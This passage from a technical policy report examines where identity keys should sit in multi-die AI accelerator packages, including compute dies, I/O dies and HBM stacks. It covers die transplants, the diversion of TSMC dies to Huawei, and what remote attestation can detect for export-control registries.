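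As with InterPUF, the percentages would be far smaller on an accelerator. *SAFE-SiP* adds only about 4.4 milliwatts to each test design, and its circuits take up about 0.1 square millimetres, roughly 0.01% of the largest die a maker can print.

Both checks are also fast. *SAFE-SiP* takes 192 clock cycles at κ = 64, or about 2 microseconds at its design speed of 100 megahertz. (The paper also mentions 1 gigahertz, but the design's slowest signal path takes 8.5 nanoseconds, too long for that speed.) *AuthenTree* takes 96 cycles at 1 gigahertz, or about a tenth of a microsecond. Sending messages between dies may well add more time than that, but a delay of this size would not matter during a boot.

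Neither scheme has run in a finished multi-die package, and both depend on the secret pattern being hard to copy. For *AuthenTree*, Tashdid and colleagues assume a PUF or something equally hard to clone. They also state that authentication will not detect malicious circuitry hidden in a die that answers correctly.

Multi-party computation seems to have limited value for today's accelerators. Its main benefit is to protect one company's secrets from another, but NVIDIA and AMD each design the main logic dies in their own packages. An identity key is also a simpler way to protect secrets, because a die can sign a nonce without revealing anything that would let someone copy it. *AuthenTree*'s requirement that several dies agree is more useful for a registry.

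### Genuine dies and matching dies

Suppose a data centre has two packages of the model type, and someone swaps a compute die in one with a compute die in the other. All six logic dies are still genuine. Their certificates are valid, their firmware matches the reference values and each signs fresh nonces correctly. A verifier that checks only whether every die is genuine will get the same result before and after the swap, however good the cryptography is.

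A key created on the wafer identifies only its own die, so stronger keys would not show which dies belong together. A data centre with 1,000 model packages has 2,000 compute dies, which can form 1,999,000 pairs. An I/O die that checked only that compute dies were genuine would accept any of those pairs, though the factory joined it to only one. Someone has to record the right combination when the dies are joined, or later.

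The maker can do this with a signed die list. For package P, the list and its signature would be

L = P ‖ p₀ ‖ p₁ ‖ p₂ and s = Sign(K, L),

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are digests of the three dies' public keys and K is the maker's private key. The list isn't secret, so it can sit in ordinary flash memory or a public database. AMD's per-die serial numbers could fill a similar list, though with weaker protection against counterfeits. Issuing every die a new certificate after assembly, with the package number in it, would have the same effect.

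A list doesn't change how the dies behave, so if an owner moves two compute dies into a package whose I/O die doesn't check lists, they will work as before. The maker also has to issue a new list after a legitimate repair.

Dies paired at assembly can enforce the match themselves. The packaging plant could write a digest of the I/O die's public key into the fuses of each compute die, and digests of the compute dies' keys into the I/O die. At boot, each compute die would keep its arithmetic units off until the I/O die proved it held the matching private key. This would require no network connection or outside verifier.

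This is a significant advantage for export control. Keys alone do not stop a die from working after it has left the registered site, but a compute die paired with another die would not start with a different one. For this protection, the compute die needs only a stored digest and a way to check a signature. Its own key allows the other die to check it in return.

Pairing also means that if the I/O die fails, both compute dies become useless, and that a mistake at the packaging plant could ruin a good accelerator. A maker that wants to recover expensive compute dies from faulty packages would probably prefer a list.

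Either method would suit the stage that Arm's lifecycle calls "integration provisioning", when a company sets up security for the dies and interposer as a packaged system. *SAFE-SiP* comes close to pairing when it stores hashes at the first boot, although whichever genuine dies are present then become the accepted set. *AuthenTree*, by contrast, is designed to let users add, replace or remove dies without authorising the whole system again, and a registry would have to record every such change.

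Even a correct list with a valid signature from every die on it doesn't quite show that the dies are still joined, because they could in principle sign in different places while someone forwarded the messages. A timed task that needs more bandwidth between the dies than any cable from the package provides would be better evidence. Pairing has the same weakness, since its messages are also short enough to forward.

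### Cost, suppliers and the lead die

The extra silicon is a small part of the cost of putting a key in every die. The largest security circuit in Tashdid and colleagues' comparison, from an earlier scheme for protecting the testing of multi-die packages, takes 5.11 square millimetres, or about 0.6% of the largest printable die. Another scheme uses signature and key-exchange methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It needs 76,999 basic FPGA logic blocks, compared with 1,740 for *AuthenTree*, and each round takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. A large compute die could probably accommodate even this scheme.

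Makers don't have to design the circuit from scratch. They could in principle put a copy of Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance's open design, on each die, though its backers have not clearly asked for that. The Open Compute Project's *cloud security integrating trust into every chip* describes a need for each chip to prove it is trustworthy "at an SOC or package level", which one copy per package would seem to satisfy.

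Putting a key in every die makes the keys harder to manage. A fleet of 100,000 MI300X accelerators would need 1.2 million die certificates instead of 100,000. If each key had an independent 0.1% chance of failing during the accelerator's life, about 1.2% of twelve-die packages would lose at least one key, compared with 0.1% of single-key packages. A registry would need a rule for packages that return only some of their signatures, and a strict rule would treat many honest owners as suspects. But eleven valid signatures out of twelve are still much better evidence than one valid signature from a package with a single key.

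A second objection is that a package may contain dies from several suppliers, each of which would run its own certificate system. A careless supplier could certify dies it never made, and one that went out of business might stop publishing revocations. The signed die list is a reasonable answer. The company that assembles the package checks each supplier's certificate once and then signs the list with its own key, so verifiers need to trust only that company. The list can't fix a supplier's bad security, but it gives a registry one organisation to hold responsible. The problem hardly arises for the main logic dies in NVIDIA's and AMD's accelerators.

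The most serious objection is that a hierarchy brings back the weakness it was supposed to remove. If the verifier accepts the lead die's summary, an attacker who controls the lead die can report compute dies that are no longer there. This is a realistic concern, because Werling and colleagues ran their own code on AMD's secure processor. Having each die sign the verifier's nonce separately is a good reply, because a compromised lead die can then block or forward answers but can't forge them. To imitate the whole model package, an attacker would have to extract three keys.

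*AuthenTree* shares the decision among several dies, which is less effective for these products. Sharing helps if one die is bad and the others are sound. But in an accelerator with eight identical compute dies running the same security firmware, a flaw in one die is present in all eight, and an attacker who can exploit it on one can probably exploit it on the others.

It is unclear whether any accelerator on sale already works this way. NVIDIA's attestation documents and AMD's driver changes and slides do not describe dies that authenticate one another. Other makers may have published such a scheme, and NVIDIA or AMD may use one internally. If either does, disclosing it and letting verifiers request each die's signature would probably help a registry more than a new generation of hardware would.

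## Whether logic dies can be moved from one package to another

If no logic die survives removal from a finished package, a valid signature from any one part is good evidence that it is still with everything it left the factory with. A key in every die would then add cost for little gain. If compute dies do survive, an owner could move them to another package and leave behind only an I/O die that still produces valid signatures for the original package. People who trust the package's joints and people who want a key in each die therefore disagree first about whether dies can physically survive removal.

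A company with a packaging line can combine loose logic dies as it likes. Once a die has been assembled into a package, moving it to another requires undoing a joint that the maker intended to be permanent.

### Loose dies in Huawei's accelerators

Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators, has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2019. The listing restricts its access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Freifeld (2025), in *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, reports that the United States blacklisted the Chinese chip designer Sophgo in January 2025, after a chip TSMC had made for it turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B. According to Data Center Dynamics, Sophgo had earlier denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

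Three published figures give the scale:

- Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. They work at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.
- Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told reporters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's order and had probably ended up with Huawei. The Japan Times (2025) carried his estimate.
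- Government officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a figure of more than 2 million, all now with Huawei. It appears in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

These figures are compatible because the officials gave only a minimum, but they may draw on some of the same information. The evidence for the diversion is stronger than the evidence for its size. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, concluded that TSMC had made the dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C. SemiAnalysis goes further and writes that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others obtained had TSMC dies.

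The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 16 companies linked to Sophgo and cites a "risk of diversion to Huawei", but gives no number of dies. SemiAnalysis also states that the US government is fining TSMC $1 billion, but The Japan Times's sources said only that TSMC could face a penalty of that size or more.

Huawei's 910C contains two of the logic dies that the 910B uses singly. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. With 2.9 million dies, Huawei could make up to 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would reduce the 910C figure to about 1.09 million. A regulator who knew exactly how many dies had gone missing therefore couldn't have calculated how many accelerators to look for.

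Huawei could also keep dies in stock and use them later. Patel and colleagues call this stock a "die bank" and say it sustained Ascend production through 2024 and 2025. In a forum copy of Bloomberg's report, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, TSMC says the dies in the 910C appeared to be the kind TechInsights analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its foreign parts during 2026.

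The dies had never been in another package, so this was not a transplant. The case still matters for placement because it shows that a compute die is cheapest to divert before assembly. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, or about $170 for each of 2.9 million dies. Anyone who harvests dies from finished accelerators has to give up far more expensive products. Epoch AI uses a price of roughly $40,000 for an NVIDIA B300 accelerator.

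An identity key would probably not have stopped Huawei. CSIS describes the dies as Huawei's own design, ordered through shell companies, so Huawei would have decided whether to include keys and who held the certificates. Investigators linked the dies to TSMC by examining the silicon, without using a key.

The US government responded by putting duties on the companies that make and package dies. In January 2025 it tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), chip factories and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip falls under the controls if it uses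 a 16/14-nanometre process or a newer one and meets criteria for its transistor count. An attestation from an approved designer can lift the presumption. (In this rule, an attestation is a statement by a company and has nothing to do with a signed report from a chip.)

### When the factory writes the key

If thieves instead divert NVIDIA's or AMD's dies on the way to a packaging plant, the designer wants to detect the diversion, and the security circuits it put in the die could help. How much they help depends on when the factory writes the key.

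A factory could set a die's fuses at several stages. *DT-MATCH* (2026), a paper on choosing which dies to join, notes that test standards for stacked chips support testing before, during and after bonding. Each test requires an electrical connection to the die, which the factory could also use to set fuses. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020) distinguishes the vendors that supply dies from the integrator that combines them. Either could write a key, the vendor before shipping the die or the integrator after receiving it.

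| When the die goes missing | What is in the die | What the maker can have on record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the wafer test | Blank fuses; perhaps a PUF that nobody has enrolled | The production lot and wafer |
| Between the wafer test and assembly | An identifier, and a key if the factory writes it this early | The die's position on the wafer and its public key, but no package |
| After assembly and final test | A key, and the digests of its neighbours' keys if the maker pairs dies | A certificate and a signed die list |

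A key written at the wafer test travels with the die. If the die later attests from an unexpected place, the maker can recognise it and revoke its certificate. But if the maker also issues the certificate that early, a stolen die has everything it needs to pass as genuine. A verifier that checks only for a valid certificate would accept it until the maker noticed the theft.

If the factory writes the key after packaging, a die stolen before then has no identity, so it can't attest and nobody can recognise it by a signature. It may also be less well protected, since factories often leave test and debugging functions open until the last stage. Its new owner might be able to write a key into the blank fuses, but the maker would never certify it.

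A maker can combine the advantages by writing the key at the wafer test and issuing the certificate only when the finished package passes its final test. A die stolen between the two tests would have a traceable key but could not pass attestation. The packaging plant would have to report each die's public key to the maker, which a signed die list requires anyway.

A stolen die could still compute without the certificate. To prevent this, the maker could ship dies locked, keeping the arithmetic units off until the die receives an authorisation that the maker has signed for its key and a specific package. The maker would issue the authorisation only to the packaging plant it had hired. This is similar to pairing dies at assembly, but it also protects a die that has not yet reached its package. However, a lost record or a fault in the authorisation system could hold up production.

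NVIDIA burns the H100's identity key into fuses "at the factory", which could refer to any of these stages. Official registers should therefore record the stage at which each model receives its key, because that determines whether a report of 500 missing dies can include their public keys to watch for.

### Moving the whole package

After assembly, the complete package is the easiest part to move. A server maker has already soldered it to a board, so the package has to survive that process, and electronics repairers routinely replace packages on boards. The joints between the package and the board are also far larger than those inside the package.

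Moving a whole package to another board leaves its set of dies intact. The keys, the signed die list and any pairing between dies still match, and the identity stays with the computing hardware, so the move does not count as a transplant when deciding where identity should be held. If an owner moves a registered GPU to another board and keeps it online, its signature is still good evidence that it is the same GPU, and a delay measurement still limits where it can be.

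The move does break any record that relies on the board, because the external security chip beside an H100 stays behind, as does a serial number stored on the board. Server serial numbers are even weaker identifiers. CSIS cites an investigation by The Information, which found that when smugglers learned of a coming inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers.

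That trick needed no work on any chip. A signed response from any logic die in the missing accelerators would have exposed it, wherever the maker had stored the key. Few smugglers have a reason to attempt anything as difficult as moving a die while inspectors still rely on labels. They would have more reason if officials began to demand signatures.

### Three kinds of joint

Whether a single die can be moved depends first on how the maker attached it.

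Solder bumps on a package substrate are the coarsest of the common joints. The die faces down, and small balls of solder connect it to the wiring below. Solder can melt more than once, so the joint itself is reversible in principle. But makers of large packages usually fill the space between die and substrate with a resin that hardens and does not melt again. The resin spreads mechanical stress across the joint, and anyone removing the die has to separate it from the resin without cracking the silicon.

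Accelerators with HBM generally attach the logic die to an interposer with much finer bumps. Epoch AI explains that the link between logic and memory needs thousands of tiny, densely packed wires, which an ordinary circuit board couldn't provide. Makers commonly surround these bumps with filler too. Removing a die from an interposer is harder than removing one from a substrate because the bumps are smaller and more numerous, the gap is narrower, and other dies are close by.

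In direct copper bonding, copper pads on two dies fuse without solder, and the insulating surfaces around the pads bond too. AMD attaches the compute dies of its MI300 series to the I/O dies beneath them this way. No layer in the joint melts before the rest, so separating the dies means breaking material. That would probably destroy at least one of them, though this is inferred from the structure of the joint, not measured.

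In an MI300X, the copper bonds between an I/O die and its two compute dies are probably much stronger than the joints between the I/O die and the interposer, so an owner might try to move whole stacks instead of single dies. If the I/O die AID 0 held the only key, the owner could leave its stack behind and take the other three, which hold 228 of the package's 304 compute units. This assumes that the stacks survive the move, that another package will start with them installed, and that AID 0 can still respond to identity checks without the other stacks.

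A key in each I/O die would cover that case with four keys instead of twelve. If copper bonding makes compute dies inseparable from the die below, the extra eight keys would add little protection against moves after assembly, though they would still help identify compute dies that went missing before bonding.

More accelerators may soon have logic stacked in this way. Epoch AI cites reports that NVIDIA will stack dies in its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, and says that Huawei plans stacked logic for an Ascend chip in 2030. Dies can also be stacked with bumps, so a registry would need to record the type of joint as well as the layout.

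### What replacing a die has shown

*Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors* describes particle physics detector modules built at PSI, a Swiss research institute. In each module, tiny bumps of indium, a soft metal, attach readout chips to a larger silicon sensor. The arrangement resembles dies on an interposer.

The PSI team could replace a faulty readout chip if it found the fault early enough. The replacement chips had a lower share of working bumps than the originals, so the team tried to minimize such repairs. After gluing the module to a base plate, the team could no longer repair it.

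This is evidence that a large piece of silicon can still be useful after one of its chips is replaced. It is weaker evidence that the removed chip could be used again, because the team was discarding faulty chips and had no reason to make them work, and its process left the bumps on the sensor. For an accelerator, the result therefore better supports the idea that someone could replace a compute die and keep the interposer than the idea that the removed die could work elsewhere.

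Indium joints are also easier to undo than joints set in hardened filler, and a pixel detector tolerates bad connections better than an accelerator does. A failed bump typically disables only one pixel in a detector, but in an accelerator it may disable part of a link that every calculation depends on.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If a die has N connections and each fails independently with probability f, all of them work with probability

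(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN).

An illustrative die with 10,000 connections attaches perfectly about 90% of the time if one connection in 100,000 fails, but only about 37% of the time if one in 10,000 fails. If spare connections let the link work around any two failures, the die is usable about 92% of the time even at the higher failure rate. Real failures tend to cluster, which would make the spares less effective.

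A die that has been in one package may have fewer spares left. *DT-MATCH* points out that a die can have several interfaces, each with its own number of defects and remaining spare capacity, so whether it is usable depends on the die it is paired with. The paper is about new dies, but a transplanted compute die that worked well with its first neighbour could likewise fail with a second, even if removing it did no damage.

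Teardowns do not show whether dies can be reused. TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had completed initial analyses of the 910C's components, after analysing the 910B's package and die the year before. But an analyst can identify who made a die as long as it is recognisable, even if it no longer works.

Manufacturers' losses are more informative. Epoch AI observes that a failed package costs more as packages hold more logic and memory. If makers could cheaply recover the good dies, a failed package would cost them little beyond the assembly work. Huawei also had a strong incentive to recover dies, because if it tried to build a million 910Cs and a quarter failed, the failed packages would hold 500,000 scarce dies, many of them perhaps undamaged. The industry still treats such failures as expensive, which suggests that recovery is unreliable or costs too much. Recovery may still be possible,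 and a smuggler might accept a success rate too low to be useful to a manufacturer.

### How many transplants would have to work

Suppose an owner takes apart 1,000 packages, each with two compute dies, to build new two-die packages. Let r be the chance that a die still works after removal and q the chance that a new package works. The owner gets about 1,000 × r × q accelerators. If r is an assumed 50% and q is the 75% reported for new 910Cs, that is 375. In practice q would probably be lower, because the 75% is for packages built with new dies. The owner would also need new interposers, memory and a packaging line.

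Shipping the original 1,000 packages intact would deliver almost three times as much computing hardware as taking them apart, at far lower cost. The only reason to take them apart is to keep the registered site responding, so the parts left behind must also work. If only half of them could still sign, 500 registered accelerators would stop responding at about the same time, and a registry would notice no matter where the maker had put the key.

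For these reasons, transplanting dies on a large scale looks unattractive today for accelerators with filled micro-bumps, and more so for dies joined by copper bonding. A state that wanted a few dozen accelerators for a particular purpose might still find it worthwhile, since it could tolerate the losses and might need only a few transplants to succeed.

The PSI repairs, the Ascend teardowns and the packaging yields do not include a case in which someone moved a compute die from one advanced accelerator package to another and it worked. A manufacturer or a government laboratory may have done so without publishing the result. A fairly small experiment could settle the matter for a given product:

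- An experienced packaging laboratory would start with working accelerators and a record of every die's identifier.
- It would try to move one compute die from each package to another package of the same model.
- It would publish how many moved dies passed the full factory test, how many of the packages left behind could still sign, and how many of both still worked after months of normal heating and cooling.

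The laboratory could publish those numbers without revealing its methods. If all of 20 attempts failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If all of 60 failed, the upper limit would be about 5%. At a 5% success rate and $40,000 for each accelerator, an owner would destroy about $800,000 of hardware for every die successfully moved. The maker could reduce the cost of the experiment by using packages that had failed final test because of a part other than the compute die.

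## Whether memory stacks should count as part of the identity

Four of the model package's eight parts are HBM stacks, so a registry has to decide whether an accelerator with a missing or replaced stack is still the one it registered. AMD's driver table has a serial number for every logic die in an MI300X but none for its eight HBM stacks.

Memory is expensive and few companies make it. In *Export Controls and HBM*, Wang put HBM at half the total cost of an H100 in December 2024, compared with 40% for manufacturing and packaging the logic. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that SK Hynix and Samsung together had more than 90% of the HBM market. Chinese accelerators used only about 1% of the world's supply that year, mostly from Samsung. Huawei was still using SK Hynix and Samsung stacks that it had bought before the United States restricted them, so it could use its millions of diverted logic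 dies only while it had memory to package with them.

Memory also limits how fast an accelerator can run a language model. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain that the model's weights stay in HBM, and that the GPU reads them again for each new token (a word or part of a word). It also reads a cache of the conversation so far. The time for one step is therefore at least

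t = (W + C) / B,

where W is the size of the weights, C the size of the cache and B the memory bandwidth. Suppose each stack in the model package delivers 1 terabyte a second, and the weights and cache take up 100 gigabytes. With four stacks, a step takes at least 25 milliseconds. With two, it takes at least 50, however fast the compute dies are.

Patel and colleagues also allege that banned HBM was still reaching China in 2025 inside GPU packages, and that end users then recovered the stacks. If they are right, memory stacks can survive removal from a package, though it is still uncertain whether compute dies can.

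On the other side, registries exist to track computing power, and the main measure in US export rules gives memory no weight. That measure, total processing performance, is

TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers multiplied. Someone could remove all four stacks from the model package without changing its TPP. The stacks also come from a different company than the logic dies, and they break down more often. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres. A registry that treated every change in memory as a change of identity would have to deal with many honest owners.

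### Loose and packaged memory in the export rules

US rules control a memory stack as a separate item only while it is not built into an accelerator. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the control list as item 3A090.c. The item covers memory with a bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by the stack's area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this threshold. Exporters need a licence to send it to Macau or to a group of countries that includes China.

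When a maker packages a stack with logic and the package's dominant function is processing, 3A090.c no longer applies. The bureau considers the controls on the finished accelerator sufficient. However, 3A090.c still covers a stack that is permanently attached to a logic chip designed as its control interface, so a base die does not exempt a stack.

Under this wording, a stack removed from an accelerator would presumably count as loose HBM again, and the rule also covers transfers within China. But if the register listed only packages, officials would have no record of the stack to compare it with.

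The Bureau of Industry and Security does require some companies to track stacks on their way to a packaging plant. Its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, last updated in February 2025, lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries ship less powerful stacks, those with densities below 3.3, without an individual licence. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and they must go straight to the packaging plant.

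If the plant's owner is not from the United States or an allied country, the plant must send the finished packages back to the exporter. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter must then confirm that the packages contain as many stacks as it shipped. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a "red flag", which the exporter must resolve before doing further business with the plant or the designer. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy within 60 days of identifying it. Up to 100 stacks could therefore go missing from a shipment of 10,000 without triggering these duties. A list of serial numbers could show whether the returned stacks are the ones the exporter sent, which a count can't.

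More recently, memory has begun to affect export rules for whole accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review if the accelerator has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to further conditions. It gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. A register that recorded only processing performance would lack the memory bandwidth figure needed to apply this rule.

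### Reading a stack's serial number

A logic die can already read a memory stack's serial number. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), a standard from the semiconductor industry's main standards body, requires each stack to have a test port that the neighbouring logic die controls. The DEVICE_ID instruction makes the stack return 82 bits through this port, including the serial number.

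| Field | Bits | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 | A code for Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron |
| Place of manufacture | 4 | The manufacturer's own code |
| Date of manufacture | 16 | Year and week |
| Serial number | 34 | A number unique to the device |
| Available channels | 8 | One bit for each channel, showing whether it is present and working |
| Other characteristics | 16 | Density, stack height, model number and supported features |

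A channel is a section of the memory with its own data connection. The serial number has about 17 billion possible values, and the logic die can read it during normal operation without disturbing the stored data. Transferring 82 bits at the port's highest speed takes less than 2 microseconds.

The 2015 standard covers an early generation of HBM. Cadence writes that every generation up to HBM3 has had the same kind of test port, though later standards may arrange the fields differently.

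The DEVICE_ID is only an identifier, because none of the test instructions JEDEC defines sends the stack a fresh challenge or returns a signature.

A memory stack's serial number would be much better evidence if the accelerator's root of trust read it directly. The test port connects the stack to the logic die inside the package, so the root of trust could sign the number before the owner's software handled it. The signed report could include a hash of all the stacks' serial numbers, like the one AMD could add for the logic dies of an MI300X. A counterfeit stack with a copied number would still pass, but someone who wants to recover valuable memory has little reason to build a counterfeit to leave in its place.

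Memory stacks' serial numbers would be easy to add to the identity if the accelerator's root of trust can reach the stacks' test ports. JEDEC allows a stack to operate without using these ports, so a registry would need the accelerator's maker to confirm that the root of trust is connected to them. NVIDIA's published attestation claims have no field for stack serial numbers.

### An honest repair that failed attestation

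The best evidence about tying memory to identity comes from an NVIDIA advisory on HBM3 in its Hopper GPUs, which describes a way to keep certain GPUs in use after part of their memory fails. Before the owner returns a faulty GPU, diagnostic software sets fuses that permanently disable the bad memory channels. The GPU then continues to operate normally.

Disabling a channel also changed the hardware measurements in the GPU's attestation report. Drivers before version r550.127.05 did not recognise the new state as legitimate, so attestation could fail with a message about mismatched measurements. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions and tells customers to upgrade. It also suggests they show their security teams the advisory to confirm that the failure came from a known hardware change and not a breach.

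The advisory is encouraging for a registry that wants to count memory. It shows that a change in a commercial GPU's memory hardware can alter the GPU's signed report, so memory configuration can be bound to identity without a key in each stack. The verifier did not have to trust a serial number from the owner's driver or send an inspector.

However, the advisory does not show that Hopper can identify its stacks. A measurement of which channels are enabled would be the same for any two GPUs with the same channels enabled. NVIDIA does not specify whether the fuses are in the GPU's logic die or in the stacks, which have their own fuses for permanent repairs. A new stack would probably leave the measurement unchanged if the fuses are in the logic die, and even if they are in the stacks, exchanging one undamaged stack for another would give the same result.

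The advisory also shows how easily a legitimate repair can look like tampering. Suppose that in one year, 1,000 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 have their memory repaired and another ten have it tampered with. If every change causes a mismatch, the registry will receive 1,010 alarms, and an official who treated each one as a diversion would be wrong 99% of the time.

NVIDIA fixed the false alarms by making newer drivers handle repaired GPUs correctly, but the advisory does not explain how. The reference values might now include the repaired states, or the comparison might ignore the affected measurements. Either change is reasonable for a bank that only wants to know whether its GPU is secure. Either may be less suitable for a registry, because if a verifier accepts every pattern of disabled channels, a passing result doesn't show whether an accelerator has lost memory since it was registered.

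A registry would do better to keep the stack's identity separate from its condition. In the DEVICE_ID, 58 consecutive bits give the manufacturer, place, date and serial number, and the other 24 describe the stack's characteristics, including which channels work. If the accelerator hashed all 82 bits, a repair that changed the channel field would make the same stack look new. If it hashed only the 58 bits and reported the channels separately, the verifier would recognize the stack and see that it had less working memory. The maker could then sign a record of the repair, and the registry would need to investigate only changes without a signed record.

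Repairs by fuse also reduce changes to the registry. A repaired GPU keeps its identity key, so its registry entry stays the same. Without these repairs, more owners would return faulty GPUs and receive replacements with different keys.

### A key in the HBM4 base die

In HBM4, the base die under the memory dies moves to a logic process, which makes it more practical to include a small root of trust with its own key. JEDEC's 2015 standard did not require a base die. Patel and colleagues call custom base dies a "revolutionary change" and list several possible uses, such as taking over the memory controller's work from the main logic die or placing computing circuits under the memory. Their list does not include an identity key, but it is mostly about performance, so the omission is only weak evidence about what memory makers plan.

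If each base die held a key, every stack could sign the verifier's nonce separately, as logic dies with their own keys could. The signature would be direct evidence only of the base die, so the verifier would still have to rely on the joints inside the stack as evidence of the memory dies above it.

Pairing each stack with its accelerator at the packaging plant, in the same way as logic dies, would bring the greater benefit, because a stack recovered from one package would be useless in another. Serial numbers can only help officials notice that a stack is missing, and only if the accelerator it came from still responds to challenges. If the recovery that Patel and colleagues allege is common, pairing would be a strong reason to put keys in memory.

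Including memory stacks in the identity would have drawbacks for memory makers and packaging companies. Adding keys to the stacks of 100,000 MI300X accelerators would raise the number of certificates from 1.2 million to 2 million. If the stacks' keys failed at the 0.1% rate assumed for logic dies, the share of packages that lose at least one key would rise from 1.2% to about 2%. The accelerator's maker would also have to handle outside suppliers' certificates, which NVIDIA and AMD can avoid for their own logic dies. With pairing, nobody could salvage good stacks from a failed package unless the maker had a secure way to release them.

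A base die that also did substantial computing could complicate the export rules, because an exporter might argue that the stack's dominant function is processing and that 3A090.c therefore does not apply. The bureau could avoid the dispute by stating how much processing a base die may do before the stack stops counting as memory.

For accelerators already in use, a registry should probably identify the package by its logic dies and record memory separately. The memory record could include the stacks' serial numbers, working capacity and total bandwidth. A verifier could check the capacity and bandwidth with a timed task. Patel and colleagues give the H100 80 gigabytes of memory at 3 terabytes a second, so reading all of it should take about 27 milliseconds. A slower result would be a reason to ask the owner about repairs, but not to remove the accelerator from the registry.

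## What a remote check reveals after a part has been swapped

A verifier in another country receives only the package's responses, so it can detect that a part has been moved only if the move stops or changes a response.

The table below applies the four placements to the model package. It assumes that the package that loses a part still starts, if necessary with another genuine part in its place. The moved part goes into another package of the same model, which has its own identity. For the first three placements, the verifier receives only the signature, not serial numbers or traffic counts. For the fourth, it requires a fresh signature from every logic die and compares the keys with the maker's signed die list.

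| Where the key is | Part that moves | Does the old identity still answer at the site? | What can the moved part answer as? | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compute die | That compute die | No | The registered package | No answer, or a different delay |
| One compute die | The other compute die | Yes | The package that receives it | No change |
| One compute die | The I/O die | Yes, through a replacement I/O die | The package that receives it | No change |
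| I/O die | One or both compute dies | Yes | The package that receives them | No change |
| I/O die | The I/O die | No | The registered package | No answer, or a different delay |
| Interposer | Any die mounted on it | Yes | The package that receives it | No change |
| Interposer | The interposer | No | The registered package | No answer, or a different delay |
| Sealed enclosure | Any part inside | No, if the seal works | Nothing, because opening the second enclosure deletes that key too | No answer |
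| Every logic die | Any logic die | Only in part | Itself, but the new package's list does not include it | A missing signature or an unexpected key |
| Any of these except the enclosure | An HBM stack | Yes | The package that receives it | No change |

A remote check gives the least useful warnings when the key is in the I/O die. Removing both compute dies from the site doesn't change the package's responses, but removing only the I/O die stops them, even though all the computing hardware is still there.

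### A fleet of 1,000 packages

Suppose the data centre near Kuala Lumpur has 1,000 registered packages of the model type, with 2,000 compute dies in total, and every package answers correctly. How many of the compute dies could be somewhere else? Let N be the number of packages and c the number of compute dies in each. If the verifier checks fresh signatures from s of those compute dies, the most that could be absent is

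D = N × (c − s).

- If one compute die in each package signs and the other is unchecked, D is 1,000, or half of the compute dies.
- If only the I/O die signs, D is 2,000, or all of them. The same is true of the interposer.
- If the verifier requires fresh signatures from every die on a signed die list, D is zero.

These figures are upper bounds that rest on four assumptions: the owner can move parts freely, a package starts with parts missing, nobody has copied a key, and the delay of each answer shows that the signing die is at the site.

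The evidence on removability lowers the first two ceilings considerably. There is no public case of a compute die working after being moved from one advanced accelerator package to another. The parts left behind also have to survive, because the registry is alerted when a package can no longer sign. Suppose the registry sends an inspector once more than ten packages in 1,000 have stopped signing, and let a be the chance that a package can still sign after being opened. On average, the owner can open 10 / (1 − a) packages before reaching that limit.

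| Chance that an opened package can still sign | Packages opened | Compute dies removed if only the I/O die signs | Compute dies removed if one compute die signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The owner reaches the ceiling only if nearly every opened package can still sign. If 50% can, and only the I/O die signs, 40 compute dies leave the site. If half of those survive the move, the owner gains 20 working dies out of 2,000. An owner who worked slowly could pass off the packages that no longer sign as ordinary breakdowns, so the registry should keep a running total of failed packages and ask to see each one.

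The ceilings also fall if a package cannot start without two working compute dies. The owner would then have to replace every die removed, so the site would still have 2,000 working compute dies, though perhaps not the registered ones.

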